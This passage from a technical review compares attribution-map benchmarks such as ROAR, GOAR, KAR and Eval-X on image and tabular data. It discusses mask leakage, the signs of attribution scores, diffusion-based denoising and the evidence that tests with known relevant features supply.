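The maps must therefore have opposite signs in the two classes. If researchers used absolute values, as they often do for heatmaps, every image in this dataset would move the same way and the classes would stay as far apart as before. Park and colleagues' three-pixel example has this problem because it gives both images the map (1, 2, 0), and subtracting the same map from two images leaves their difference unchanged. GOAR can separate (1, 2, 0) from (2, 1, 0) only if the map for the second image has the opposite sign.

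With the right signs, the shift separates the two-pixel maps far more sharply than the other methods do:

| Change to the images | Accuracy with map (1, 2) | Accuracy with map (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the top-ranked pixel | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| Shrink both pixels, by any factors above zero | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Add noise with variance 10 times the score | 70.6% | 74.6% |
| Subtract the map | 50.0% | 99.5% |

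Subtracting (1, 2) from the class mean (1, 2) leaves (0, 0). Subtracting (2, 1) leaves (−1, 1), which still separates the classes almost perfectly. Shifts of other lengths along (2, 1) do little more to reduce accuracy, which never falls below 99.3%.

A gap this large is not always desirable. The map (0, 1) ignores the weaker pixel, but a shift along it can reduce accuracy to 96.6%, so it scores better than (2, 1), which marks both relevant pixels. A map scores well on the shift test by pointing in the direction that separates the classes, not by marking every relevant pixel.

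The effect of a misaligned map also depends on whether its errors vary from image to image. In the 64-pixel dataset, if each map is off by 60 degrees in a new random direction, the errors carry no class information. Accuracy still falls to 50%, but the shift has to be twice as long as with no error. At 45 degrees, it has to be 1.41 times as long. If every image in a class has the same error, however, no shift is long enough to bring accuracy down to 50%, and an error of only 10 degrees keeps it at 99.4% or higher.

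An error shared by the images in one class remains as a difference between the classes. A shift can also create class information where there was none, which is another form of mask leakage. Suppose a pixel has mean 0 and noise variance 0.3 in both classes, and the map gives it a positive score in one class and a negative score in the other. Shifting the pixel by half a unit, in opposite directions for the two classes, lets a retrained classifier reach 81.9% accuracy from that pixel alone. Shifting it by a full unit raises the accuracy to 96.6%.

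### GOAR's full procedure

GOAR combines the shift with steps meant to remove this new signal. Park and colleagues, who report that it separates attribution methods that ROAR and ROAD score almost alike, proceed as follows:

1. Compute a signed map v for each image x and choose how far to shift.
2. Subtract the map, which gives x − v.
3. Add a little random noise w, which gives x − v + w.
4. Remove the noise with a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images by denoising in many small steps.
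5. Train a new classifier on the resulting images.
6. Repeat with longer shifts, and count the images that any of the classifiers so far has misclassified.

Retraining has the same purpose as in ROAR, but it also lets the classifier learn any pattern the shift has introduced.

Networks readily learn such patterns. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, studied perturbations that are invisible to people but stop networks from learning anything useful from a dataset. Linear models fitted to the perturbations alone, each labelled with its image's class, reached 91.5% to 100% training accuracy, against 49.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images. Some of these perturbations were adversarial examples, which change an image slightly so that a trained network gets it wrong. Subtracting an input gradient is closely related, because it moves the image in the direction that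 lowers its class score fastest. When Yu and colleagues added simple artificial patterns to the training images, networks learned those patterns and ignored the real content.

Steps 3 and 4 try to remove these patterns by returning the image to the data manifold, the set of images that look realistic. Part of a map usually points along the manifold, such as a change that makes a 3 look more like an 8, and part points off it, such as a scatter of unrelated dots. GOAR should keep the effect of the first part and discard the second.

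In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of an attribution map lies along the image manifold. They approximated the manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them, and divided the length of the map's on-manifold part by the length of the whole map. For one dataset of 1,024-pixel digit images with a 10-dimensional manifold, a random vector would score about 0.1. On all six datasets, the input gradient scored higher than a random vector but lower than SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and gradient times input.

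These differences could affect GOAR's scores. If two maps shift an image by the same length but denoising discards more of one shift, the image with that shift ends up closer to the original. The input gradient may therefore need a longer shift than SmoothGrad, even if its on-manifold part points in an equally good direction.

### How noise and denoising remove a pattern

GOAR adds noise before using the diffusion model to hide small patterns created by the shift while leaving large class differences mostly readable. Suppose a pixel is always 0 in realistic images, and the shift moves it to +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other. A retrained classifier can read the class from it perfectly. After noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added, the classifier's accuracy from that pixel alone is only Φ(0.2), or 57.9%. With a real class difference of ±1 in another pixel and no other noise,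 accuracy from that pixel would still be Φ(2), or 97.7%.

Noise alone is not enough to remove a pattern that covers many pixels. If 100 pixels are each shifted by 0.1, a classifier can average out the noise and get back to 97.7% accuracy. The diffusion model also has to pull those pixels back towards values that occur in real images.

The method comes from image editing. In *SDEdit*, Meng, He and colleagues (2021) turned rough coloured strokes into realistic pictures by adding noise and then denoising. They found that more noise made the pictures more realistic but less faithful to the strokes. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used the same approach to clean adversarial examples. They proved that as noise increases, the distribution of adversarial images can only move closer to that of clean images.

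The same theorem holds when neither distribution is adversarial, so noise also brings the distributions of two ordinary classes closer together. The method works only because small added patterns disappear before the content that defines the class. Nie and colleagues therefore recommend enough noise to remove the perturbation but not so much that it destroys the class content, and *NADD* (2026) reports more misclassified images when the noise is too strong.

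GOAR sets the amount of noise through the diffusion model's timestep, which runs from 0 for a clean image to T = 1,000 for pure noise. Park and colleagues treat the subtracted map as noise and find the timestep that matches its size. They then add enough real noise to advance the timestep by another 0.16T. Their denoiser covers the full range in 25 steps, so this adds four denoising steps.

Longer shifts therefore get more denoising, and at some point the diffusion model starts to replace the image's content. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024), ImageNet photographs changed class abruptly when the noise reached about 0.6T. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) also found sharp jumps in classification error as noise increased. If GOAR's models had the same threshold, the shift could account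 for at most 0.44T before denoising alone began to change classes. The threshold may well differ for CIFAR-10's much smaller images. Park and colleagues' control replaces the map with a random vector. A random shift of the same length gets the same amount of denoising, so a map's advantage over it should come from the map's direction.

Unlike SDEdit, GOAR denoises deterministically. Park and colleagues chose this so that denoising would not alter important signals in the image. But a deterministic denoiser may only shrink an unrealistic pattern, and a retrained classifier can sometimes amplify what remains. The removal is irreversible because of the added noise, but the code in Park and colleagues' appendix resets the random seed each time the projection function runs. If they call it on one batch after another, each batch gets the same set of noise patterns. A classifier could in principle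 learn these patterns and subtract them, though this would be hard in practice.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion model may fail to remove off-manifold patterns that vary slowly across the image. A faint tint, for example, is easy to mistake for ordinary lighting. If a map's shift tinted the images of each class differently, the tint could remain after denoising and reveal the class.

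They also count computing time among GOAR's main limitations. Projecting all of CIFAR-10 takes 3 to 4 minutes on one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, and each map needs a new projection at each shift length. Comparing eight maps at ten lengths would take 80 projections, or roughly four to five hours, plus the time to train 80 classifiers.

### Counting every image ever misclassified

Accuracy can recover when a shift goes too far. In the 64-pixel dataset, accuracy is 92.8% at both α = 0.9 and α = 1.1, so a benchmark that tested only those two strengths would miss the complete loss of information between them. GOAR's last step is therefore to count errors cumulatively. Once a classifier misclassifies an image at some strength, the image stays in the count, even if later classifiers get it right.

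The count prevents the curve from recovering, but it no longer measures the accuracy of any single classifier. In the 64-pixel dataset, the errors at α = 0.9 and α = 1.1 affect different images, about 7% at each strength. Adding the errors from random guessing at α = 1 brings the total to about 57%, although no single classifier does worse than chance. With more tests near α = 1, the count would approach 100%. The result therefore depends on the number and spacing of the strengths, so only curves measured at the same strengths are comparable.

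The count can also rise when no information has been removed, because repeated training runs make different mistakes. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Their accuracy averaged 94.42%, but only 60.7% of them classified one particular test image correctly. The chance that at least one of five new networks would misclassify that image is 92%.

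*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) found that two networks trained with different random seeds disagree on about as many test images as either gets wrong. At Jordan's average error rate of 5.6%, a cumulative count could therefore reach about 8.4% after two runs, even without any shift. Retraining on unshifted images once for each strength would show how much of GOAR's count comes from variation between runs.

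## Tests on data whose relevant features are known

Nobody knows which pixels in a photograph should matter, so a flat accuracy curve can have several causes. With artificial data and very simple models, researchers can work out the correct attribution map in advance. Three such tests are relevant to all-or-none erasure. ROAR passed the first, run by its own designers, but did badly in the other two, which Park and colleagues used to support GOAR.

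### ROAR's own check

Hooker and colleagues generated each example in their 16-value dataset with the formula

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10.

The class depends on whether the hidden number z is positive. The weights a are non-zero only for the four informative values. The disturbance η affects all 16 values in proportions set by the weights d, and ε is a little extra noise. The weights a and d stay fixed across the dataset, while z, η and ε are new for each example.

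They fitted a least-squares model, which has an exact solution, and erased values in three orders: the true ranking, a random ranking, and the true ranking inverted. Only the inverted ranking kept retrained accuracy level until 75% of the values were gone, so ROAR correctly scored the worst possible ranking as poor.

The formula also allows a rough calculation of the curves, which is not in their paper. Suppose that n values are left, m of them informative, that the weights are of average size, and that ε is independent for each value. For n of at least 2, the best possible accuracy is then about

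1/2 + arctan(√(m(1 − 1/n)))/π.

With all 16 values, this gives 85% accuracy. Under the true ranking, accuracy falls to 50% after four removals. Under the inverted ranking, it is still 83% after twelve removals, then 80% after thirteen and 75% after fourteen. With one informative value left, accuracy is only about 53%, because the shared disturbance is roughly ten times as strong as the class signal and no other value remains from which to estimate the disturbance.

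ROAR's success here shows that it can distinguish informative values from uninformative ones. However, a single intact value is almost useless in this dataset, so the test does not cover the redundant data on which Park and colleagues' argument depends, where one intact value is enough.

Hooker and colleagues had warned about redundancy, so they measure accuracy at many levels of removal and expect a sharp drop to reveal a redundant set. They cite the sharp drop in the 16-value test as an example, but none of that test's inputs is a copy of another.

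Measuring at many erasure levels would reveal the drop, but the drop gives little information about the ranking. If 10 of 100 inputs are identical copies, each sufficient to identify the class, and the other 90 are irrelevant, a map that ranks all ten copies first makes accuracy collapse at 10% erased. If a map ranks nine of them first and the tenth last, accuracy collapses only at 100%, as it does for a map that ranks all ten last, because the position of the drop depends only on the lowest-ranked copy. The drop may also come too late to be seen, since the paper's image experiments stop at 90% erased.

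### Gaussian data with 64 equal pixels

Park and colleagues tested redundant data directly, using the 64-pixel dataset described earlier (class means of ±1, noise variance 0.3). They trained a small network and found that its input gradients pointed along the difference between the class means, which is the correct direction. They then spoiled the gradient v by mixing it with a random vector w of length 1:

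v_λ = λv + (1 − λ)w.

The map ranges from pure noise at λ = 0 to the pure gradient at λ = 1. ROAR and ROAD produced curves so similar across all values of λ that the plotted symbols overlap. GOAR's curves differed, with performance falling sooner and further the closer the map was to the true direction.

Park and colleagues say this follows directly from accuracy dropping only after all the relevant pixels are gone. That explains why the ROAR and ROAD curves are flat, since the Φ formula gives almost perfect accuracy with only four pixels left, but not why the curves for different λ coincide. If the noise variance were 30 instead of 0.3, accuracy would fall steadily, from 93% with all the pixels to 85% with half of them, and the curves would still be identical.

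They coincide because every ranking of 64 equally informative pixels is equally good. The ideal gradient also has the same value at every pixel, and adding the same number to every score does not change their order, so for any λ below 1 the random vector alone decides the ranking. ROAR would receive equivalent random masks whether the map was 90% gradient or pure noise. It gave these maps the same score, as a benchmark that uses only ranks should, but that score does not reflect the direction of the map, which a ranking cannot represent.

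A small change to the data would have let the test distinguish good rankings from bad ones. Suppose only 32 of the 64 pixels differ between the classes, and ROAR ranks pixels by absolute score. Removing the top half of the pixels ranked by the true map leaves no class information, so accuracy is 50%. Removing the top half ranked by a random map leaves about 16 relevant pixels, and accuracy is still almost 100%. Whole-pixel erasure would therefore separate the two maps by about 50 points, even though the relevant pixels are redundant.

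The geometry also predicts GOAR's result. Each class mean is 8 from the midpoint between the classes, so a shift of length 8 in exactly the right direction makes the classes coincide. The accuracies below are for a single classifier retrained after a shift of that length. They are calculated assuming that v has length 1, like w, and without GOAR's denoising or cumulative count.

| λ | Best accuracy after a shift of length 8 |
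|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% |
| 0 | 100% |

The map with λ = 0.5 would need a shift of 11.3 to reach 50%, which is within the range that Park and colleagues plotted. The experiment therefore confirms that GOAR measures direction. Because the noise is different for every image, the experiment does not test the harder case of errors that all the images in a class share.

### Spoiling maps where pixels are unequal

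In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) used a similar design on real images, whose pixels do differ in importance. They took maps from an established attribution method and replaced growing proportions of each map with random noise, from none to all in steps of 20%. The noisier versions should be worse whatever the quality of the original map, so the correct order of the six versions is known. They ran this test on a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them, and on Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse heatmap from a network's internal layers.

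Their own benchmark also erases whole pixels. It fine-tunes the classifier once on randomly masked images, then erases a random part of the top-ranked pixels, never more than the share erased in fine-tuning. The table gives rank correlations with the known order when the most relevant pixels are erased first. Here, −1 means the order is correct and +1 means it is exactly reversed.

| Benchmark | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
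|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure without retraining | −0.68 | +0.81 | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | +0.99 | −0.83 | +0.63 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR distinguished the maps in all four cases but put the Grad-CAM versions in nearly the reverse order on CIFAR-100. When the least relevant pixels were erased first, ROAR ordered the maps correctly every time. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's errors to mask leakage and possible problems with training. Leakage cannot fully explain the CIFAR-100 result, because erasure without retraining also got the order badly wrong there, and a classifier that never sees the masks in training cannot learn from them. F-Fidelity's results show that a benchmark using all-or-none erasure can still order the maps correctly or mostly correctly.

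### Comparing benchmarks with a model's coefficients

The third test uses tables of data instead of images. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) built *OpenXAI*, a software framework that compares attribution maps with the coefficients of a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. They preferred a model's coefficients to a rule for generating the data because a map should describe the model, which may not rely on the features that determine the class.

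OpenXAI measures agreement in six ways. The first four look only at the K most important features.

- Feature agreement (FA) is the share of these features that the map and the coefficients have in common.
- Rank agreement (RA) also requires each shared feature to be in the same position.
- Sign agreement (SA) requires the same sign instead of the same position.
- Signed rank agreement (SRA) requires both.
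- Pairwise rank agreement (PRA) is the share of all feature pairs that the map puts in the right relative order.
- Rank correlation (RC) compares the two complete rankings.

Park and colleagues calculated how well each benchmark's performance drop correlated with these scores across attribution methods. Positive correlations are good here. They used Adult (personal data on 45,222 people, with 13 features), Heloc (9,871 credit records, with 23 features) and OpenXAI's synthetic dataset (5,000 examples, with 20 features). They replaced ROAD with Eval-X because ROAD needs neighbouring pixels to fill in erased ones.

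| Dataset | Benchmark | FA | RA | SA | SRA | PRA | RC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | GOAR | +0.97 | +0.88 | +0.15 | +0.90 | +0.95 | +0.93 |
| Adult | ROAR | −0.75 | −0.37 | −0.77 | −0.42 | −0.75 | −0.84 |
| Adult | Eval-X | −0.48 | −0.82 | +0.75 | −0.79 | −0.49 | −0.34 |
| Heloc | GOAR | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.92 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.82 |
| Heloc | ROAR | −0.63 | −0.41 | −0.68 | −0.42 | −0.71 | −0.80 |
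| Heloc | Eval-X | −0.52 | −0.74 | −0.46 | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.26 |
| Synthetic | GOAR | +0.66 | +0.98 | +0.59 | +0.98 | +0.70 | +0.53 |
| Synthetic | ROAR | −0.87 | −0.44 | −0.91 | −0.43 | −0.84 | −0.92 |
| Synthetic | Eval-X | −0.24 | −0.78 | −0.15 | −0.78 | −0.31 | −0.09 |

GOAR has the highest correlation in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception is sign agreement on Adult, where GOAR scores +0.15 ± 0.20 and Eval-X scores +0.75 ± 0.08. Park and colleagues say only that GOAR leads "in almost all cases".

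That exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. If GOAR correlates at 0.97 with feature agreement and 0.15 with sign agreement, then feature agreement and sign agreement can correlate with each other at no more than about 0.39. In Agarwal and colleagues' published scores for Adult, they correlate at 0.997, because nearly every feature that a method correctly places near the top also has the right sign. The methods in the two papers differ slightly, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The 0.15 correlation may come from a different way of calculating sign agreement, or from an error.

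The high correlations also rest on less evidence than 18 comparisons would suggest. Park and colleagues' experiments use six attribution methods and a random control, so each correlation is probably calculated from about seven points. Those points tend to fall into groups. On Heloc, Agarwal and colleagues report a feature agreement of 1.00 for the input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient by the feature values, scores 0.21. SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others, scores 0.20, and random attributions score 0.15. A benchmark that ranked the first three methods above the others would correlate at nearly +1 even if it ordered the methods within each group at random.

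(Integrated gradients can match the coefficients exactly only if OpenXAI's version leaves out the usual multiplication by feature values.)

### Why the correlations are negative

All 18 of ROAR's correlations are negative, and so are 17 of Eval-X's. If intact features only made every map's accuracy curve the same, ROAR's correlations should be scattered around zero. Some could still be strong by chance, since seven unrelated points give a correlation at least as strong as −0.63 about one time in eight. The six measures overlap heavily, so these are closer to three results than to 18, but the consistent sign still suggests that both benchmarks systematically gave better scores to maps that matched the coefficients less well. The differences in score could be very small, because correlation ignores their size.

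A two-column example, not taken from the cited papers, shows how this can happen. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent normal variables with mean 0, and let the class be 1 when 2x₁ − x₂ is positive. The coefficients are proportional to (2, −1). GOAR requires the maps to have opposite signs in the two classes, so the coefficient map is (2, −1) for class 1 and (−2, 1) for class 0. Each benchmark erases one column per example by setting it to zero. The table shows the best accuracy a retrained classifier can reach and the accuracy of an ideal Eval-X classifier. Accuracy is 100% before erasure, and lower accuracy after erasure is better.

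| Map | ROAR, highest score first | ROAR, largest absolute score first | Eval-X, highest score first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 100% | 65% | 75% |
| Coefficients × values | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Random | 75% | 75% | 75% |

OpenXAI would give the coefficient map a perfect score. ROAR ranks it last if it erases the highest-scoring column first, which is how Park and colleagues define the procedure. Every class 1 example then loses its first column and every class 0 example its second, so mask leakage occurs: the retrained classifier can identify the class just from which column is blank.

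Cai and colleagues prove a related result in their analysis of the sign issue. Suppose two classes share a feature that is stronger evidence for one than for the other. ROAR erases the feature from the class it favours, where its score is positive, but leaves it in the other class, where its score is negative. The feature then appears only in that other class and identifies it with certainty, so ROAR has made the feature more informative.

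Ranking by absolute score stops the leak, because the coefficient map then erases the first column in both classes. The coefficient map now does better than the random map. It still does worse than coefficients × values, because erasing a feature changes a linear model's sum by the coefficient times the feature's value. A large coefficient has little effect on an example whose value for that feature is close to zero. Multiplying by the values therefore finds the column that decided each example, and erasing that column leaves nothing to predict the class from.

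So ROAR and OpenXAI disagree partly because they give high scores to different things. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular attribution methods all approximate a model near a given input, but vary that input in different ways. SmoothGrad adds noise to it, integrated gradients scales it up and down, and KernelSHAP switches features on and off. The paper also proves that no single explanation can be accurate for every kind of variation. ROAR and Eval-X switch features off, whereas GOAR moves an input along a direction. A logistic regression's coefficients are the direction in which its output changes fastest, so some of the agreement between GOAR and OpenXAI follows from how the two are defined.

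The use of coefficients as the standard is disputed. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) argues that OpenXAI favours gradient methods and the similar method LIME because they can recover the coefficients exactly. But these methods give every person in the table the same importance scores, so they cannot explain an individual prediction. A bank customer who asks why a loan was refused would get the same answer as every other customer.

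This mismatch is especially useful for explaining Eval-X's negative correlations, because Jethani and colleagues designed that benchmark to avoid mask leakage. In the two-column example, Eval-X still scores coefficients × values 25 points higher than the coefficients themselves. Song and colleagues found that ROAR and ROAD are biased towards blurry masks on images, but this bias cannot explain the results for either benchmark here, because the columns of a table have no spatial arrangement to blur.

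The example does not show how much each cause contributed to the real correlations. Leakage would affect only ROAR, yet ROAR's correlations are more negative than Eval-X's on some measures and less negative on others. Repeating the comparison with absolute scores would show how much of ROAR's result comes from the signs. Intact features do not cause the reversal in the example, because accuracy still falls to chance when the map takes the values into account, even though one informative column always remains intact.

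## Whole-pixel erasure on real images

Unlike the artificial data in the preceding section, photographs have some pixels that are much more informative than others, and their neighbouring pixels largely repeat one another. Hooker and colleagues measured how far a retrained classifier can exploit this repetition. They erased pixels at random, without using an attribution map, and retrained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on what remained. The table gives its accuracy on ImageNet and on two narrower image collections, Food 101 (food) and Birdsnap (500 bird species).

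| Share erased at random | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| 10% | 72.65% | 80.66% | 60.11% |
| 50% | 69.13% | 75.80% | 51.10% |
| 90% | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |

With 90% of the pixels gone, the retrained network keeps more than four-fifths of its original accuracy on ImageNet and Food 101. Without retraining, its ImageNet accuracy would be 0.5%. Accuracy falls further on Birdsnap, probably because similar species differ only in small details. The accuracy curves slope downwards, whereas the ideal classifier for the 64-pixel Gaussian data stayed near 100% and then collapsed. Some of the initial drop on ImageNet may come from how Hooker and colleagues prepared the altered images, since accuracy never exceeded 74% on any altered version, however few pixels were missing.

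Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, went further and kept only 5% of each CIFAR-10 image, about 51 of its 1,024 pixels. They chose these pixels by backward selection, starting from the full image and repeatedly masking the pixel whose loss least reduced a trained network's confidence in its prediction. New networks trained on the remaining pixels scored 92.49%, against 92.52% for networks trained on full images. Four people shown a sample of the 5% images identified only 19.2% of them.

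Mask leakage may explain some of this apparently very strong evidence that a few intact pixels are enough. The selection depends on the class that the original network predicted, so the positions of the surviving pixels could encode that prediction, as they did with L2X. Consistent with leakage, Carter and colleagues found that a ResNet18 scored 94.8% on the pixels selected for it, but a second ResNet18 that differed only in its training run scored 25.8% on the same pixels. They instead interpret the difference as a sign that CIFAR-10 contains many alternative patterns and that each network relies on its own.

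Random selection avoids the problem, because the positions have nothing to do with the image. With a random 5% of the pixels, retrained networks scored 50.25% on CIFAR-10's ten classes, while networks trained only on full images scored 9.98%, about chance. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 scored 55.70% on a random 10% of the pixels with retraining and 0.28% without it. A small random sample of pixels therefore carries a lot of class information, but a network cannot use it until it has trained on such images.

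Carefully chosen pixels are an exception. An Inception v3, another convolutional network, was trained only on full ImageNet images. It scored 77.21% on full images and still scored 73.87% on the 10% of pixels kept by backward selection, which searched for pixels that would preserve that network's confidence. On a random 10% of pixels, it scored 0.75%.

### Networks that tolerate missing patches

Some networks can handle missing parts of an image without retraining. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from ImageNet photographs and compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer of similar size. The ResNet is a convolutional network and needs a complete image, so they painted the missing patches black. The vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so they could simply leave the missing ones out.

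The ResNet's predictions soon changed, even when Jain and colleagues removed the least prominent patches first. The predictions drifted towards classes such as crossword puzzle, maze and carton, which suggests that the network was reacting to the pattern of black squares. By the time a quarter of the image was missing, they had little to do with the picture. The transformer mostly kept its original predictions even with large parts of the image missing. Training a ResNet with half the patches blacked out at random made it much more tolerant of missing patches, while similar training hardly changed the transformer. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes the same weakness, in which a model misclassifies a masked input that still contains the relevant features.

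Intact pixels can keep accuracy high only if the classifier can use them. Retraining makes this possible, as does an architecture that can ignore gaps. A convolutional network with neither usually fails because almost any mask disrupts its predictions.

That failure can also make different maps score the same. Jain and colleagues tested maps from LIME, which switches patches on and off and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. For each network they compared four maps: its own, one from a separately trained network of the same type, one from the other type of network, and a random one. They removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. On the ordinary ResNet, all four maps changed predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, its own map changed them fastest, the map from the other transformer came second, and the ResNet's map and the random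 one had little effect. The maps also scored differently on a ResNet trained with missing patches.

Here, tolerance of missing patches made all-or-none erasure better at separating maps. This limits the hiding argument, which suggests that a tolerant classifier should hide the differences between maps. One likely reason for the result is that each patch contains 256 neighbouring pixels, so removing it also removes most of the pixels that could have replaced any one of them.

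### Basic methods that score worse than random

Hooker and colleagues' main experiment used maps to choose the pixels. Their basic methods were the input gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. The table gives the percent accuracy after retraining with 10% of the pixels remaining. In the "erased" columns, ROAR has removed the top 90%, so lower is better. In the "kept" columns, only the top 10% remain, so higher is better. The last row is SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to input gradients.

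| Ranking | ImageNet, erased | ImageNet, kept | Birdsnap, erased | Birdsnap, kept | Food 101, erased | Food 101, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Input gradient | 66.8 | 67.6 | 56.1 | 57.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 70.4 | 60.3 | 62.6 | 80.9 | 82.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 71.0 | 59.8 | 62.6 | 75.7 | 77.3 |
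| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 63.3 | 12.4 | 55.3 | 8.3 | 73.1 |

Under ROAR, the best and worst of the three basic methods differ by only 3.62 points on ImageNet, 4.22 on Birdsnap and 5.17 on Food 101. All three methods do worse than random erasure on every dataset. Hooker and colleagues say this holds for every share of pixels they tested erasing, although their full results show guided backpropagation doing slightly better than random when 10% of the pixels are erased.

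Park and colleagues' argument predicts the narrow range, but not that random erasure would outperform the three methods. If any few intact pixels were enough to identify the class, random erasure would remove about as much class information as the three methods. Instead, it removes much more, with a gap of 18 to 22 points on Birdsnap. The 10% of pixels that these methods rank lowest must be unusually informative, or their positions must reveal the class.

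The "kept" columns help to explain this. On Birdsnap, the 10% of pixels that integrated gradients ranks highest give 62.6% accuracy, and the 10% it ranks lowest give 60.3%, while a random 10% gives about 38%. For ordinary SmoothGrad, the corresponding figures are 64.6% and 65.0%, respectively, close to the 66.65% from intact photographs. Both the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked pixels therefore give much higher accuracy than a random sample.

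The sign issue discussed earlier would produce this pattern, because strongly negative pixels rank last and unimportant pixels, which score near zero, rank in the middle. Hooker and colleagues tested this by squaring the scores, which gives the same ranking as taking absolute values. The basic methods then did slightly better than random, and guided backpropagation improved by 8.43 points at 90% erasure. Squaring also changes the shape of the masks, so this test cannot rule out that mask leakage contributed.

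Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison on handwritten digits (MNIST) and two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and STL10. The input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random on all three datasets. The most striking result was for integrated gradients on the digits, where a network retrained on the lowest-ranked 10% of the pixels scored 97.0%, against 78.6% for a random 10%. In their illustrations, a 7 erased this way looked like a 1, and a 9 looked something like a 4, but a retrained classifier can learn which leftover strokes belong to which digit.

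The order of the three methods also changed with the dataset. Integrated gradients ranked first on STL10 and last on the digits. In one example, Cai and colleagues ranked the integrated gradients scores by absolute value, and accuracy after erasure was 6% lower than with random erasure. The signs of the scores therefore explain much of why erasing pixels by attribution score lowers accuracy less than random erasure. Intact pixels are still part of the explanation, because the negative pixels can keep accuracy high only if a small number of them is enough to do so.

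### Keeping the top-ranked pixels

Hooker and colleagues called the "kept" version of their test KAR (Keep and Retrain) and judged it "a poor discriminator between estimators". Its scores do cover a much smaller range than ROAR's across all their methods, but the ranges are almost the same for the three basic methods. The gap between the best and worst of these three is 3.4 points on ImageNet, 5.1 on Birdsnap and 5.0 on Food 101 under KAR, compared with 3.6, 4.2 and 5.2 under ROAR.

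ROAR appears to separate attribution methods better mainly because SmoothGrad-Squared and similar methods score more than 40 points better on it than the basic ones. KAR reverses that order, with all three basic methods scoring above random on every dataset and SmoothGrad-Squared scoring below all three, level with random on ImageNet. Since the two tests rank the methods differently, a wider spread of scores is not enough reason to choose one test over the other.

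Cai and colleagues dispute Hooker and colleagues' verdict on KAR. Squared methods rank pixels by magnitude and the basic methods rank them by signed score, which partly explains ROAR's wide range. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the keep test ranked integrated gradients first, SmoothGrad second and the input gradient third on all three datasets. With 10% of the pixels kept, their STL10 scores were 72.0%, 62.7% and 60.4%, against 60.2% for random. The top two were almost level on CIFAR-10, at 83.9% and 83.5%.

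They regard the consistent order as support for the keep test, because theory favours integrated gradients. But nobody has a correct map for these photographs, so the order does not independently confirm the test. Mask leakage is also a bigger danger with the keep test than with ROAR, because it improves a map's score under the keep test but worsens it under ROAR. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still counts both tests among the more defensible ones, although the computation they require has restricted them to small experiments.

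Cai and colleagues also tried a version of ROAR that takes less compute, ranking pixels by absolute score and retraining only the network's final layer. With 90% of the pixels erased from CIFAR-10 images, the three methods and random erasure all scored between 19.1% and 20.3%, where chance is 10%. These scores are as close together as any in Park and colleagues' examples, but for a different reason: most of the network was not retrained and still could not process the damaged images, so accuracy was near its floor whichever pixels remained.

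### A plateau on CIFAR-10

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) give the clearest example of a flat curve in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. They ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 with seven attribution methods. For integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks), accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. The remaining pixels, about 307 of 1,024, were enough for the retrained network to perform as well as on full images.

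Zhang and colleagues conclude that these three methods fail to identify the features that matter. The plateau alone does not establish that, because a map could rank many relevant pixels correctly and still leave enough others intact to keep accuracy from falling. They also ran a test on ImageNet that did not involve retraining, in which they inserted or deleted pixels in order of importance and measured the original network's output. Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP scored poorly on this test too.

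The other four methods did lower accuracy in the same ROAR test. They were Grad-CAM, extremal perturbations (which searches for a smooth mask that preserves the prediction), and two methods that use noise to find which information the network needs. All seven methods were tested with the same images, kind of retraining and all-or-none erasure. Whole-pixel erasure therefore does not produce the plateau for every map, and whether the plateau appears depends on which pixels the map leaves behind.

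Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations scored slightly better than the two noise-based methods, one of which was InputIBA, developed by Zhang and colleagues. They suspected that the first two methods scored better because their maps were smoother. When they smoothed InputIBA's maps, its score rose to about the level of those two.

### Maps that ROAR clearly separates

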